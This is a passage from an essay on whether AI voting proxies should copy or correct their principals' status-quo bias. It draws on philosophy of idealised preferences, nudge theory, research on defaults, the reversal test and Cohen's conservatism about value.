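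Yudkowsky also wants distant future selves to have more power to stop an action than to start one. Correcting status-quo bias usually does the opposite, since it adds support for a specific change. By his reasoning, a proxy would need much better evidence to vote for a new network because of a distant extrapolation than because of a misread line.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein faced a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. Their book *Nudge* (2008) proposes that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein examines the phrase in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) and distinguishes three kinds of case.

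In the first kind of case, people already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them act on it. Edna, a professor, thinks she should join her university's pension plan but never gets round to it. She is glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically. In the second, people know they have a self-control problem, like a smoker who wants to quit. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had such a problem.

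He compares nudges that serve people's existing aims to a GPS device, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to her. He accepts that such nudges are paternalistic, but about means rather than ends. A proxy that corrects its principal's bias could be defended in the same way. But a driver enters her destination herself, whereas a proxy often has to infer its principal's aims from votes that may include the bias.

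The third kind of case is the hardest for a correcting proxy. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. Either way, she is better off by her own judgment. Sunstein concedes that the test can't be used to choose between the plans. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

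A bus voter could easily be like Mary. If the measure passes, the new network becomes the status quo, and the same bias that made her oppose it will make her want to keep it. If the measure fails, she will be content with the old network. So her approval afterwards can't show that the proxy was right to correct her. Her view before the vote is better evidence, if she had one.

The economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. One covers self-control problems that people acknowledge. The other relies on "latent preferences", which people supposedly have underneath their errors, and Sugden considers this plainly paternalistic. If a voter complains that she always votes no when she is tired, she has already disowned part of her voting record and given her proxy permission to depart from it. Without such a complaint, the proxy lacks that permission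 and has to infer a latent preference.

### Reflection could end in more than one place

Railton's advisor, A+, has to learn an enormous amount, and the order might matter. Railton thinks we can often say how one small change in belief would change someone's desires, and that a long series of small changes could lead to A+. But he admits that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if".

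Sobel defends idealisation against Enoch, but he had earlier attacked its most ambitious form. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argues that defining someone's well-being by what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. One of his examples is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses a person might have, her fully informed self would need to know what each would be like for her, but after several of them that self could no longer experience one as a first. Velleman (1988), Rosati (1995) and Loeb (1995) also doubt that anyone could accurately grasp every life open to her.

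*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's argument, describes two ways of building the advisor. In the first, the advisor lives through the options in sequence and remembers them all, so earlier lives affect how later ones seem. In the second, the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, which leaves separate verdicts that may conflict. Gwern thinks the objection demands too much, because it assumes that the advisor must never make a mistake.

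This could change how the first bus voter votes. Suppose she first reads about failed transport reforms, settles on 5 units of endorsed caution, and interprets everything she reads afterward in that light. If she had started with accounts from people who can't get to work on the current buses, she might have settled on 1 unit. She would vote against a plan with a net gain of 4 in the first case and for it in the second, even though she would have read the same material and made no error in either case.

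Railton can accept some of this. He says that if A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, A has several equally good options. Deciding most ballot measures also requires much less than comparing whole lives. A voter can understand two bus plans without living under each. Measures on assisted dying or abortion come closer to Sobel's cases, because experience can change how someone weighs them.

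A designer could simulate the voter's reflection in many different orders and act only when nearly all of them lead to the same result. Yudkowsky suggests something similar. When there is too much of this kind of unpredictability, which he calls "spread", he wants the AI to leave the question open and ask its programmers instead of guessing. A proxy built this way would have no idealised answer on some measures, so it would still need another rule for those.

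### Advice from a stranger

Even if reflection led to a single answer, the voter might not identify with the person who reached it. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her ideal advisor needs empathy to grasp how this hurts them, but the woman herself may lack it. The advisor may then want her to stop, but she may not care. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it.

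Rosati also doubts that such an advisor is possible. The advisor would have to fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of cheerful obtuseness, and a mind flexible enough to do that might have no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the idea is troublesome but doesn't prove that it's impossible. He adds that whether ordinary people would care about their advisor's wishes is an empirical question.

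The problem is worse in politics. A voter who distrusts transport planners might trust them if she knew everything they know. A proxy that voted as she would on reflection would then side with people she opposes. Someone could defend its vote by saying that she would agree if she knew more, but politicians say the same about their opponents.

Sobel answers the charge of alienation with everyday examples. Visitors ask local people which restaurants are good, and nobody finds it threatening to want a meal because of what the locals say. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may still be the kind of person who would love it. In both cases, the desire is the person's own once she sees the option accurately. This reply is good when trying the option or hearing about it would change her mind, but much weaker when she would first have to become a different sort of person.

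Carlsmith raises a different worry, arguing that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and sometimes have to create themselves now. Voting can be part of that, since a person may find out what she thinks about assisted dying by having to decide how to vote. Until she does, the proxy has no reflective view to predict.

### Preferences as the wrong target

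A proxy that copies its principal's bias and one that corrects it both try to satisfy preferences of some kind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong goal for a general-purpose AI assistant. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that these preferences are sometimes incomplete and shift with time and context. They think an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, as a good human assistant would, and that everyone with a stake should take part in agreeing on those standards.

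They do allow some correction. When someone's preference changes because she has learned or reasoned more, they regard following the informed preference as a "partial solution". This fails when her values themselves change, whether because she drifts, takes up a new way of life or adapts to hardship, since the later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one. Long reflection could easily include such changes, and a proxy that simulated it would have to decide which ones counted.

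Judging a voting proxy by the standards of its role instead of its principal's preferences doesn't settle what a good proxy does when she is about to vote no because of a bias she would disown. But other voters have a stake in how proxies vote, so under this approach neither the principal nor the company that built her proxy would set those standards alone.

### Which objections reach light correction

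Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept an account that required only what a person could actually take in, since Rosati herself refers to ordinary conditions in which a person is free of distress and aware of the available information. Murphy (1999) also suggests that a more modest information requirement might avoid Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms.

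Light correction requires even less idealisation, because the proxy only has to work out how the same voter would vote if she were rested and had read the question properly. It doesn't have to imagine her living several lives or acquiring new sympathies, and the order in which it corrects for fatigue and misreading makes little difference. She would also recognise the result as hers. Even on the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant would presumably point out a misread sentence.

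The effects of wording are harder to correct. Sunstein describes a patient, Thomas, who is unsure about an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, but declines if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Some voters may be like Thomas, voting no when a measure would "replace" the bus network and yes when it would "modernise" it, even after reading carefully. Light correction can remove the effect of a misleading title only when the voter has a view that doesn't depend on the wording. A proxy could test for such a view by predicting her vote under several fair wordings. If the prediction flips, it should treat her view as unknown.

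Light correction is also limited because it does little about the bias itself. If all 4 units of the first voter's unendorsed bias came from the old buses already running, rather than from fatigue or wording, a lightly corrected proxy would still require a net gain of more than 5. It would vote no, just like a copying proxy. Correcting more of the bias would mean predicting what she would think after a longer argument, and the objections about order, alien advisors and changing values would then begin to apply.

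When a measure matters to her, the proxy can avoid some of that guesswork by putting the argument to her before the vote. It could tell her that she would probably keep the new network if the city already had it, and ask whether this changes her mind. If it does, the proxy can vote yes based on her actual view. If she still prefers the old buses, the proxy should vote no.

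## The case for letting the principal choose

A third view lets the principal choose between copying and correcting, a choice the earlier arguments left to whoever builds the proxy. One voter may want her proxy to reproduce all her habits, while another may be fed up with voting no whenever she is tired, and neither has to accept the other's standard. Schneier and Sanders would let a principal set how often her proxy checks in with her. The third view adds a setting for how far the proxy may depart from the vote it predicts she would cast.

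### What the settings could be

At the end of a long ballot, the first bus voter's 5 units of reluctance consist of 1 unit of endorsed caution, 2 of fatigue and 2 of other bias. Her proxy could offer her these settings:

| Setting | What the proxy does | Plan with a net gain of 4 | Plan with a net gain of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Requires more than 5 | No | No |
| Light correction | Removes the fatigue, requires more than 3 | Yes | No |
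| Remove all unendorsed bias | Requires more than 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Tell me when the votes differ | Shows her both predicted votes | She decides | She decides |
| Reserve transport issues | Leaves the measure to her | She decides | She decides |

At present, designers usually pick the standard. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class experiment whose designers wanted each student's agent to vote as the student would after carefully reading the proposal, which is close to light correction. They tested the agents against votes the students had cast earlier on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing how those votes would be used. If a student had only skimmed the proposals, an agent that voted exactly as the designers wanted could have scored lower as a result.

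The setting that notifies the principal when the votes differ takes little of her time. For the first bus voter, it would send a message only about measures whose net gain is above 1 and at most 5. Habermolt, a public platform described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, has a similar step. Agents deliberate on people's behalf, then return to them so that each person can revise her agent's statements.

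The message could sway her, though. If a proxy that has read the whole guide tells her that she would vote yes on reflection, she may agree without reflecting. The proxy could reduce this pressure by giving the reasons for both votes at equal length, but some would remain.

Reserving an issue for the voter to decide herself makes sense for questions like assisted dying, where she may find out what she thinks only by having to decide. Each reserved issue takes up some of the attention she wanted to save by using a proxy, so she would probably reserve only a few.

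### Permission and paternalism

A friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes is helping her if she asked for it and interfering if she didn't, however good the motive. Likewise, a proxy that removes its principal's bias on her instructions is acting on her judgment that some of her votes don't serve her, not substituting its own judgment of her interests. Her instruction also meets Sugden's objection to latent preferences, since the proxy no longer has to guess whether she disowns the bias.

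A principal's permission covers only what she could understand when she gave it. The instruction "Ignore the effects of fatigue" is easy to understand, and she can picture the votes it would change. "Vote as I would if I knew everything" leaves much more to the proxy's discretion. Her answer might be yes or no depending on the order in which she reflected on the issues, and she hasn't chosen an order. Her permission therefore supports light correction much better than full idealisation.

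Permission to correct a bias also doesn't make the proxy better at finding it. Someone who has agreed to hide the cigarettes doesn't have permission to hide the wine as well. Similarly, a proxy that mistakes the second bus voter's endorsed caution for bias and corrects it has gone beyond its instructions, even if she chose correction.

The case is harder when a general instruction conflicts with a particular wish. Suppose a voter tells her proxy in January to correct her status-quo bias, and the proxy predicts that in November this bias would lead her to vote no on a bus measure. If she actually considers the measure and says no, the proxy should vote no, because a competent person's current choice comes first. But if the no is only a prediction, the proxy should follow the January instruction until she says otherwise, because it is all she has actually said on the matter and she gave it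 so that the proxy would depart from such predictions. This gives authorised correction an advantage over unrequested copying, which acts on a choice she never made.

### The factory setting

Many people never change default settings. If a proxy comes with bias correction switched off, some principals will leave it off because that is the default, and if it comes switched on, some will leave it on for the same reason. Status-quo bias can therefore affect the principal's choice about how to handle status-quo bias. A designer who wants to respect that choice has to decide whether to accept it as it is or correct it, and adding a setting for that decision would raise the same problem.

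How much this matters depends on the strength of defaults, the options that take effect when people do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points on average. Across all studies, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

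An effect of that size could decide a referendum. In the invented city vote, 48,000 of 100,000 people would vote yes unaided, and proxies that corrected every user's bias would add 3,120 yes votes. Suppose 40% of proxy users turn correction on when it is off by default, and 67% keep it when it is on by default, a gap of 27 points. If the bias is spread evenly among users and the company leaves correction off by default, correction adds 1,248 votes and the bus measure fails with 49,248. If the company turns it on by default, correction adds about 2,090 votes and the measure passes with about 50,090.

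The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect, and two were significantly negative. Defaults affected consumer choices more than environmental ones, and Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold their consumer preferences less firmly. Few people will have a firm view on how far a proxy should correct them, so a default for that choice seems likely to have a fairly large effect. But 27 points is not a reliable forecast, because the search for studies ended in May 2017, before Hidalgo proposed a digital twin for voters.

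Defaults also worked better when people were likely to see them as advice or as the status quo. Principals could easily see a factory setting as both, particularly if they trust the company. How easily people could switch made no detectable difference, which suggests that a prominent settings button wouldn't be enough. But that result is weak, because Jachimowicz and colleagues relied on two coders' ratings of each study's design, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch.

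### Making people choose

A company can avoid setting a default by making each principal choose before the proxy starts work. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied an American financial firm that had accidentally required this kind of choice for its workplace pension. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join, and about 5% failed to return it. The firm then moved to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

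The researchers compared people hired between January and July 1997 with people hired in the same months of 1998, about 2,300 in each group. After three months, 69% of those who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% of those who didn't have to. The second group took 30 months to reach the level the first reached in three. The gap was 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after 42 months.

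People leave defaults that don't suit them, but slowly. The United States holds federal general elections every two years, so a voter who took thirty months to change an unwanted setting would go through at least one election with that setting still in place.

Having to choose quickly doesn't seem to have made people careless. Employees who filled in the form picked savings rates similar to those that comparable colleagues reached after thirty months, and their rates varied less once the researchers adjusted for pay, age, sex and marital status. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, and the firm also introduced loans and new investment funds when it changed systems. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive. If so, the form's true effect was larger than 28 points.

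In their mathematical model, requiring a choice works better when people procrastinate and differ widely in what suits them. The researchers add, from outside the model, that a default works better when people understand their own best option less well than the planner does. Voters probably differ widely in how much of their caution they endorse, and changing a setting is easy to put off. They may not understand the settings well, but the company is hardly a better judge of which parts of their caution they would endorse. On balance, these conditions favour making the principal choose.

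Even the pension form had a default, since the firm treated a missing form as a refusal, though it didn't advertise this. A proxy can have a more neutral fallback. Until the principal chooses a setting, the proxy casts no votes and she keeps voting for herself, so nobody ends up with a standard she didn't pick.

The wording and order of the options could still sway the principal, but a company can measure how much a default distorts people's choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a study in which 82% of people chose to donate when donating was the default, 79% when they had to choose, and 42% when not donating was the default. Compared with requiring a choice, the first default changed the donation rate by 3 percentage points and the second by 37. A company could divide its new users into three similar groups, start one with correction on and one with it off, and make the third choose.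 If it then needed a default, it would know which one distorted people's choices less.

Letting the principal choose can still be defended even though no way of asking her is perfectly neutral. Choosing the proxy's setting is a single decision that she can make on a free morning, whereas a long ballot requires thirty decisions when she is tired. Removing the preselected option removes the largest known source of bias in that decision, and asking her again after each election lets her correct a mistake.

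### What people want from an agent

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey in which respondents preferred systems that ask permission before acting, even if this makes them slower. That fits the setting that tells a principal when her votes differ, though the survey was about AI agents in general, and a voter with thirty measures to get through may be less patient.

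Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had people try being represented by an AI agent. They recruited 746 Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and party, and asked them to divide budgets among four priorities on topics such as deepfakes or privacy. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a different topic each time. In one, she discussed the budget herself with four AI agents playing members of the public and other representatives. In another, an agent interviewed her and then argued for her in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when the single system wrote the budget.

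The researchers had already limited how far the agents could depart from their principals' stated views. An agent could change the position it argued for if someone disproved its principal's reasons and the change suited her character, but it could never claim that she had changed her mind. The researchers also randomly varied how cooperative each agent was. Less cooperative agents pushed harder for their principals' views, and participants who had them were keener on being represented, relative to taking part themselves, than participants with more cooperative agents. This suggests that people like an agent that defends their views firmly. But the instruction to be uncooperative covered tone and willingness to compromise as well as changes of position, so the comparison doesn't isolate how people feel about correction.

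A proxy's setup screen could use a question from their closing survey. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether an agent should maintain and defend a person's opinions when new information comes up, or learn and adapt them. Half saw "maintain" first and half saw "learn" first, a sensible precaution against bias toward the first option. Participants also rated how important it is that agents change their mind only when the person they represent would. That question would be less useful for choosing a setting, because supporters of copying and of correction could both answer "extremely important" while disagreeing about whether "would" refers to the voter on an ordinary evening or after long reflection.

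People also changed their own views slightly less when an agent represented them. Participants gave their preferred budget before and after each process, and on average they changed it by 15.4 percentage points when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent represented them (p = 0.004). Some of the change in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency, since there was no control group that answered twice without a process in between. The represented participants also followed their agents' discussion. Someone who doesn't see how her proxy votes would have less reason to reconsider her views, and would know less about which of her habits she wants corrected.

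### How well people choose

In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang tested whether people can tell which of two agents will follow their preferences better. Their 267 American participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Each participant also decided whether an agent should work from her past choices or from her instructions, and then made 13 new choices herself. Her bonus could depend on what the agents chose, so she had a reason to take the tasks seriously.

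Agents working from participants' past choices matched 74% of their new choices, and agents working from written instructions matched 71%. An agent given two past choices did as well as one given written instructions. Past choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. Yet participants did not delegate to the agent that matched them better significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Most picked the agent they believed was more accurate, but they were often wrong about which one that was and greatly overestimated the difference in accuracy.

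Each agent answered only 13 questions for each participant, so one or two lucky matches could decide which agent scored higher, and even a perceptive participant could have picked the wrong one. Lotteries are also very different from ballot measures. The experiment shows that people are poor judges of which agent will predict them better, but it doesn't show that they couldn't choose between copying and correction.

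Authorised correction has a more serious problem. Past votes can't show which part of a voter's caution she endorses, so a principal who wants correction has to describe it in words, and participants in Ellis and Huang's study were not very good at putting their preferences into words. When Ellis and Huang had an AI system write the instructions instead, agents that followed them did about as well as agents working from past choices. A proxy could draft instructions for its principal to edit, but a draft based on her voting record would include her bias, and she would have to notice and remove it.

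The 3-point gap can be read another way. Ellis and Huang counted an agent as right when it matched what the participant went on to choose, so they measured descriptive fidelity. If a participant wrote down a rule she believed in and then broke it, an agent that followed the rule would score worse even though it kept to the standard she endorsed. The instructions did worst for people whose choices departed most from the standard theory of rational choice, which is as consistent with people breaking their own rules as with their writing poor instructions. The same request for correction could also affect one proxy more than another, because when past choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

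Helping to build a proxy may make people worse judges of it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) found signs of this among 12 British participants who designed agents to represent them on home energy. Each participant filled in a survey, which an AI system used to draft a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers clearly differed, the system revised the description and tried again. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

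Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But on the new scenarios, agreement about which side to take ranged from complete to almost none across participants. Participants sometimes chose neither side, which the agents never did. On a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available, whenever an agent and its participant took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the participant against. In a vote, that would look just like a correction for status-quo bias, even though nobody had asked for one.

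Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The interview usually ended with the agent giving a good answer, because the system had revised the agent until it gave one. People also tend to accept flattering general descriptions as personal ones, and to like things they have helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to match it. That may have been real reflection, but it makes a principal's approval poor evidence that her proxy has understood her.

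The study used 12 people, one model and an unfamiliar subject, so it can only suggest that overtrust is a danger. It had no group who received agents without helping to design them, so it can't show that taking part in the design caused the trust. Some of the disagreement may come from people who had no settled view and would have answered differently on another day.

The participants never saw how their agents did on the new scenarios, but a voting proxy could easily show its principal how it does on new measures. She would first mark her own votes on a dozen measures that were not used to set up the proxy, and it would then show her how it would have voted on each one under each setting. If light correction changes two of her votes and removing all the supposed bias changes five, she can look at those measures again and decide which changes she agrees with. She could then choose a setting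 by its effect on her own votes, which is easier to judge than a general description of correction.

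## Is favouring the status quo a mistake?

A correction setting is useful only if part of the principal's reluctance to change is a mistake by her own standards. Philosophers and economists disagree about how often such reluctance is a mistake. If favouring the status quo is usually reasonable, a proxy has little to correct, even if that preference strongly affects how people vote.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. But *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) defines it as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and leaves open whether that is irrational. Nebel suggests asking whether a person would keep her preference if she learned that the option wasn't the current one. If she wouldn't, she probably has the tendency. That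 tendency could be caution she endorses or a bias she rejects, so finding it doesn't show that a proxy has anything to correct.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord developed their test for arguments about human enhancement. Many people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, and most of them would say the same about lowering it. These views imply that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small move either way makes things worse. When a quantity can take a wide range of values, very few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who rejects both changes should explain why the present level is a local optimum.

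The same reasoning works for a tax. Suppose a city pays for its buses with a 1% local sales tax that raises $50 million a year. A ballot measure would increase the rate to 1.2% and the revenue to $60 million, and a voter opposes it. The test has five steps:

1. Identify the quantity that the measure would change, which here is the tax rate.
2. Consider a change in the opposite direction, to 0.8% and $40 million.
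3. If the voter would welcome the cut, she passes. She thinks the tax is too high, and her no follows from that.
4. If she opposes the cut as well, ask her why 1% is better than the rates on either side of it.
5. If she has no good answer, suspect status-quo bias.

A voter who fails the test has to explain her preference, but she isn't necessarily wrong. She may have a good reason that she can't put into words, or 1% may happen to be the best rate. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify keeping things as they are. They give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would have no obvious benefit. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people's present heights, so the cost of adapting them is reason enough to leave height alone.

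The bus-tax voter might answer that earlier voters pushed the rate up and down until it settled at 1%. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar argument, that evolution may have already set some human traits at their best levels. They think it works only if conditions haven't changed much and if what helped our ancestors reproduce also makes people's lives go well now. If the city settled on 1% when it was half its present size, the voter's answer is weak. The rate that past majorities accepted may also never have been the best one by her values.

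The test is less useful for some ballot measures than for others. Replacing the bus network in the running example isn't a move along a scale, so it has no opposite to consider. The test is also less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord also say their tests may change fewer minds on economic policy than on human enhancement, perhaps because people have more experience of economic change and are less biased about it. That matters because ballots often include taxes and spending. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

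### The double reversal test

A voter could pass the first test by saying that any change would be more trouble than it's worth. Bostrom and Ord have a second test for that reply. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply is going to cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and people clearly seem right to take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to prevent this. But if people leave the water alone, they will be as intelligent as the therapy would have made them had the chemical never been there. Bostrom and Ord infer that using the therapy would have been good in that case too.

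For the bus tax, the quantity to follow is the money spent on buses:

1. The voter thinks that spending either more or less than $50 million would be worse.
2. Suppose a slump cuts the city's retail sales by a sixth, so that a 1% tax would raise only about $42 million. Ask whether she would increase the rate to 1.2% to keep spending at $50 million.
3. If she would, suppose that sales recover years later and the 1.2% tax is about to raise $60 million. Ask whether she would cut the rate back to 1% to hold spending at $50 million.
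4. If she would leave the rate alone, she accepts a 1.2% tax and $60 million of bus services. Today's measure offers the same thing, so she has a strong reason, at least at first sight, to vote for it.

The city has to hire the same extra drivers however the extra $10 million arrives, so her answer in the third step already reflects the trouble of hiring them. Bostrom and Ord think it also reflects the risks.

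The result is less decisive for a tax than for the poison. Nobody would defend poisoning the water, so the earlier objection to the therapy must be dropped. But a voter could sensibly want a tax to return to its old rate after an emergency. If she would leave it at 1.2%, that may be because 1.2% has become the status quo by then, and the same bias would then explain both of her answers. Her views conflict, and she could resolve the conflict by changing either answer.

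### Costs, reliance and risk

Nebel, like Bostrom and Ord, accepts the real burdens of change (c in the bus example) as a good reason to keep things as they are. All three mention the United States, which might be better off with metric units but would face enormous costs in switching. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily overstate the burdens of change, which are usually temporary, while the benefits last. Suppose the first bus voter needs a month to learn routes she will use for ten years. If she weighs that month as though it would never end, the excess belongs in u.

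People also make plans around existing rules. Someone may have bought a flat because a bus stops outside it. Moving the stop would harm her, and that harm belongs in c. Such reliance can look like bias. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord treat this as evidence of bias, and the gap is probably too large for reliance to explain all of it. But some households may have bought appliances, or a generator, to suit the supply they had.

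It is harder to say whether favouring the status quo because of risk is a mistake. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty includes the chance of a pleasant surprise, so it favours the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. It also matters whether the city can reverse its decision. Suppose a bus plan is equally likely to gain or lose the city 6 units a year. If the city has to sell its depots and can never go back, the average gain is zero. If it can return to the old network after a year at no cost, the average gain is zero in the first year and 3 units in each later year, because the city keeps the plan only if it works.

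A voter may want a margin of safety on top of these averages, perhaps because a failed network would strand people who don't own a car. That margin belongs in e if she would stand by it after thinking it over, and in u if she wants it only because failures are easier to picture than successes. Bostrom and Ord suspect that this difference makes status-quo bias stronger.

Nebel also argues that sticking with the status quo can save the effort of deliberating. Nebel always cycles the same way to a given place, because working out the best route every time would be too much effort. For the same reason, a voter with thirty measures on her ballot might sensibly vote no on the ones she hasn't studied. A proxy wouldn't need to copy this habit, since it can study all thirty.

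### Not knowing who will gain

Voters can reject a change that would benefit most of them even if none of them is biased. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show this with an example that also works for the bus measure. Suppose a city has 100 voters, who care only about their own gains and losses. Forty live next to the new routes and know they would each gain 2 units. Of the other sixty, twenty would also gain 2 and forty would lose 2, but none of the sixty knows which group they are in.

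If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, the measure would pass by 60 votes to 40, and the city would gain 40 units overall. But each of the sixty voters who don't know has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 2, an average loss of about 0.67. They all vote no, and the measure fails by 60 to 40, even though nobody has reasoned badly or shown any special dislike of risk.

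Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a measure that most of them turn out to dislike. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this mistake is less likely to last than the mistake of rejecting a good measure. People in a city that adopts a bad measure find out that they have lost and can repeal it, but if the city rejects a good one, nobody learns who would have gained, so the next vote goes the same way. They think this helps explain why business groups in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms beforehand and defended them once they were in place.

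In *Resistance to Reform*, a reply with the same main title, Ciccone (2001) argues that uncertainty needn't work against reform overall. In Ciccone's simplest example, all voters are equally uncertain about whether they will gain or lose, and this uncertainty blocks only changes that would lower total income. Suppose 60 people in a city would gain 1 each and 40 would lose 2 each. Informed voters would pass the measure, although the city would lose 20 overall. Uncertain voters would each expect to lose 0.2 and would reject it. Ciccone also notes that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, including some who would have opposed it at the start. Reliance can therefore protect a new policy as well as an old one.

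For each of the sixty uncertain voters, the possible loss is a cost of the change, so it counts towards c. Their v is about 0.67, their c is about 1.33, and e and u are both zero. A copying proxy and a correcting proxy would both vote no. But a proxy that had studied the route map and knew where its principal lives and works might be able to tell her whether she would gain. If all sixty had proxies like this, the measure would pass by 60 to 40, even though no one's bias had changed. A researcher who saw only the vote totals could easily conclude that the proxies had removed a bias when they had only provided information.

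### Existing things of value

Nebel uses an imaginary case to set all these costs aside. A genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The road signs will reverse themselves, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. If all reluctance to change were like this, any reluctance beyond what the real costs justify would be a mistake.

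The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that favouring the status quo is not always a mistake. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. In Cohen's view, someone who would always make the swap cares about the value in a thing but not about the thing itself.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's David. They suppose that Michelangelo could destroy the statue and use its rare material to make an Eve that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. Cohen's view implies that he should leave David alone. The statue has what Cohen calls particular value, which belongs to it as the particular valuable thing it is. A thing can also have personal value through its connection with someone, as a wedding dress does when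 its owner wouldn't exchange it for a finer one. Cohen's third idea, which he treats more briefly, is that people should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

Cohen thinks it may be right to replace an existing thing if the replacement is good enough, though people should still regret the loss. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader formulates this as replacing x with y only if y − x > Δ(x), where x and y are the values of the two things and Δ(x) is the extra weight x gets for already existing. The correcting proxy's rule, v − c > e, has the same form, with e in place of Δ(x).

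Suppose the new bus plan would demolish a handsome 1930s bus station, and the second bus voter's 5 units of endorsed caution come entirely from her regard for the station. She agrees that the plan would leave the city better off by 4 units, but she votes no. She would accept a plan with a net gain of 6 units, although she would be sorry to lose the station. Cohen admitted that conservatism is "an expensive taste", since it means giving up value to keep valuable things.

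Cohen's principle covers much less than status-quo bias does. A bus station can be worth keeping for its own sake, but it's hard to see how a 1% tax rate or the 70–30 research budget in the 1988 experiments could be. Nebel thinks the principle can help someone pass the reversal test when a change in either direction would damage something valuable, such as an existing way of life. This is only a partial defence, because the benefits of change may still outweigh the damage.

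The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* dismisses the principle as status-quo bias presented as a theory. If people are irrationally attached to whatever exists, they would probably find Cohen's examples convincing even if he were wrong, which is a good reason to trust the examples less. But this doesn't show that attachment to David is irrational, which Cohen denies.

Bader has more specific objections. Once Eve existed, it would deserve the same protection as David. If people count that future protection in advance, the extra weight given to each can cancel out and the bias has no effect. If they don't, they should regret the exchange beforehand and may have to be glad of it afterwards. Cohen also doesn't explain how to treat existing bad things. If good things get extra protection, perhaps bad things should get extra hostility, which could give people reason to replace a bad thing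 with something slightly worse.

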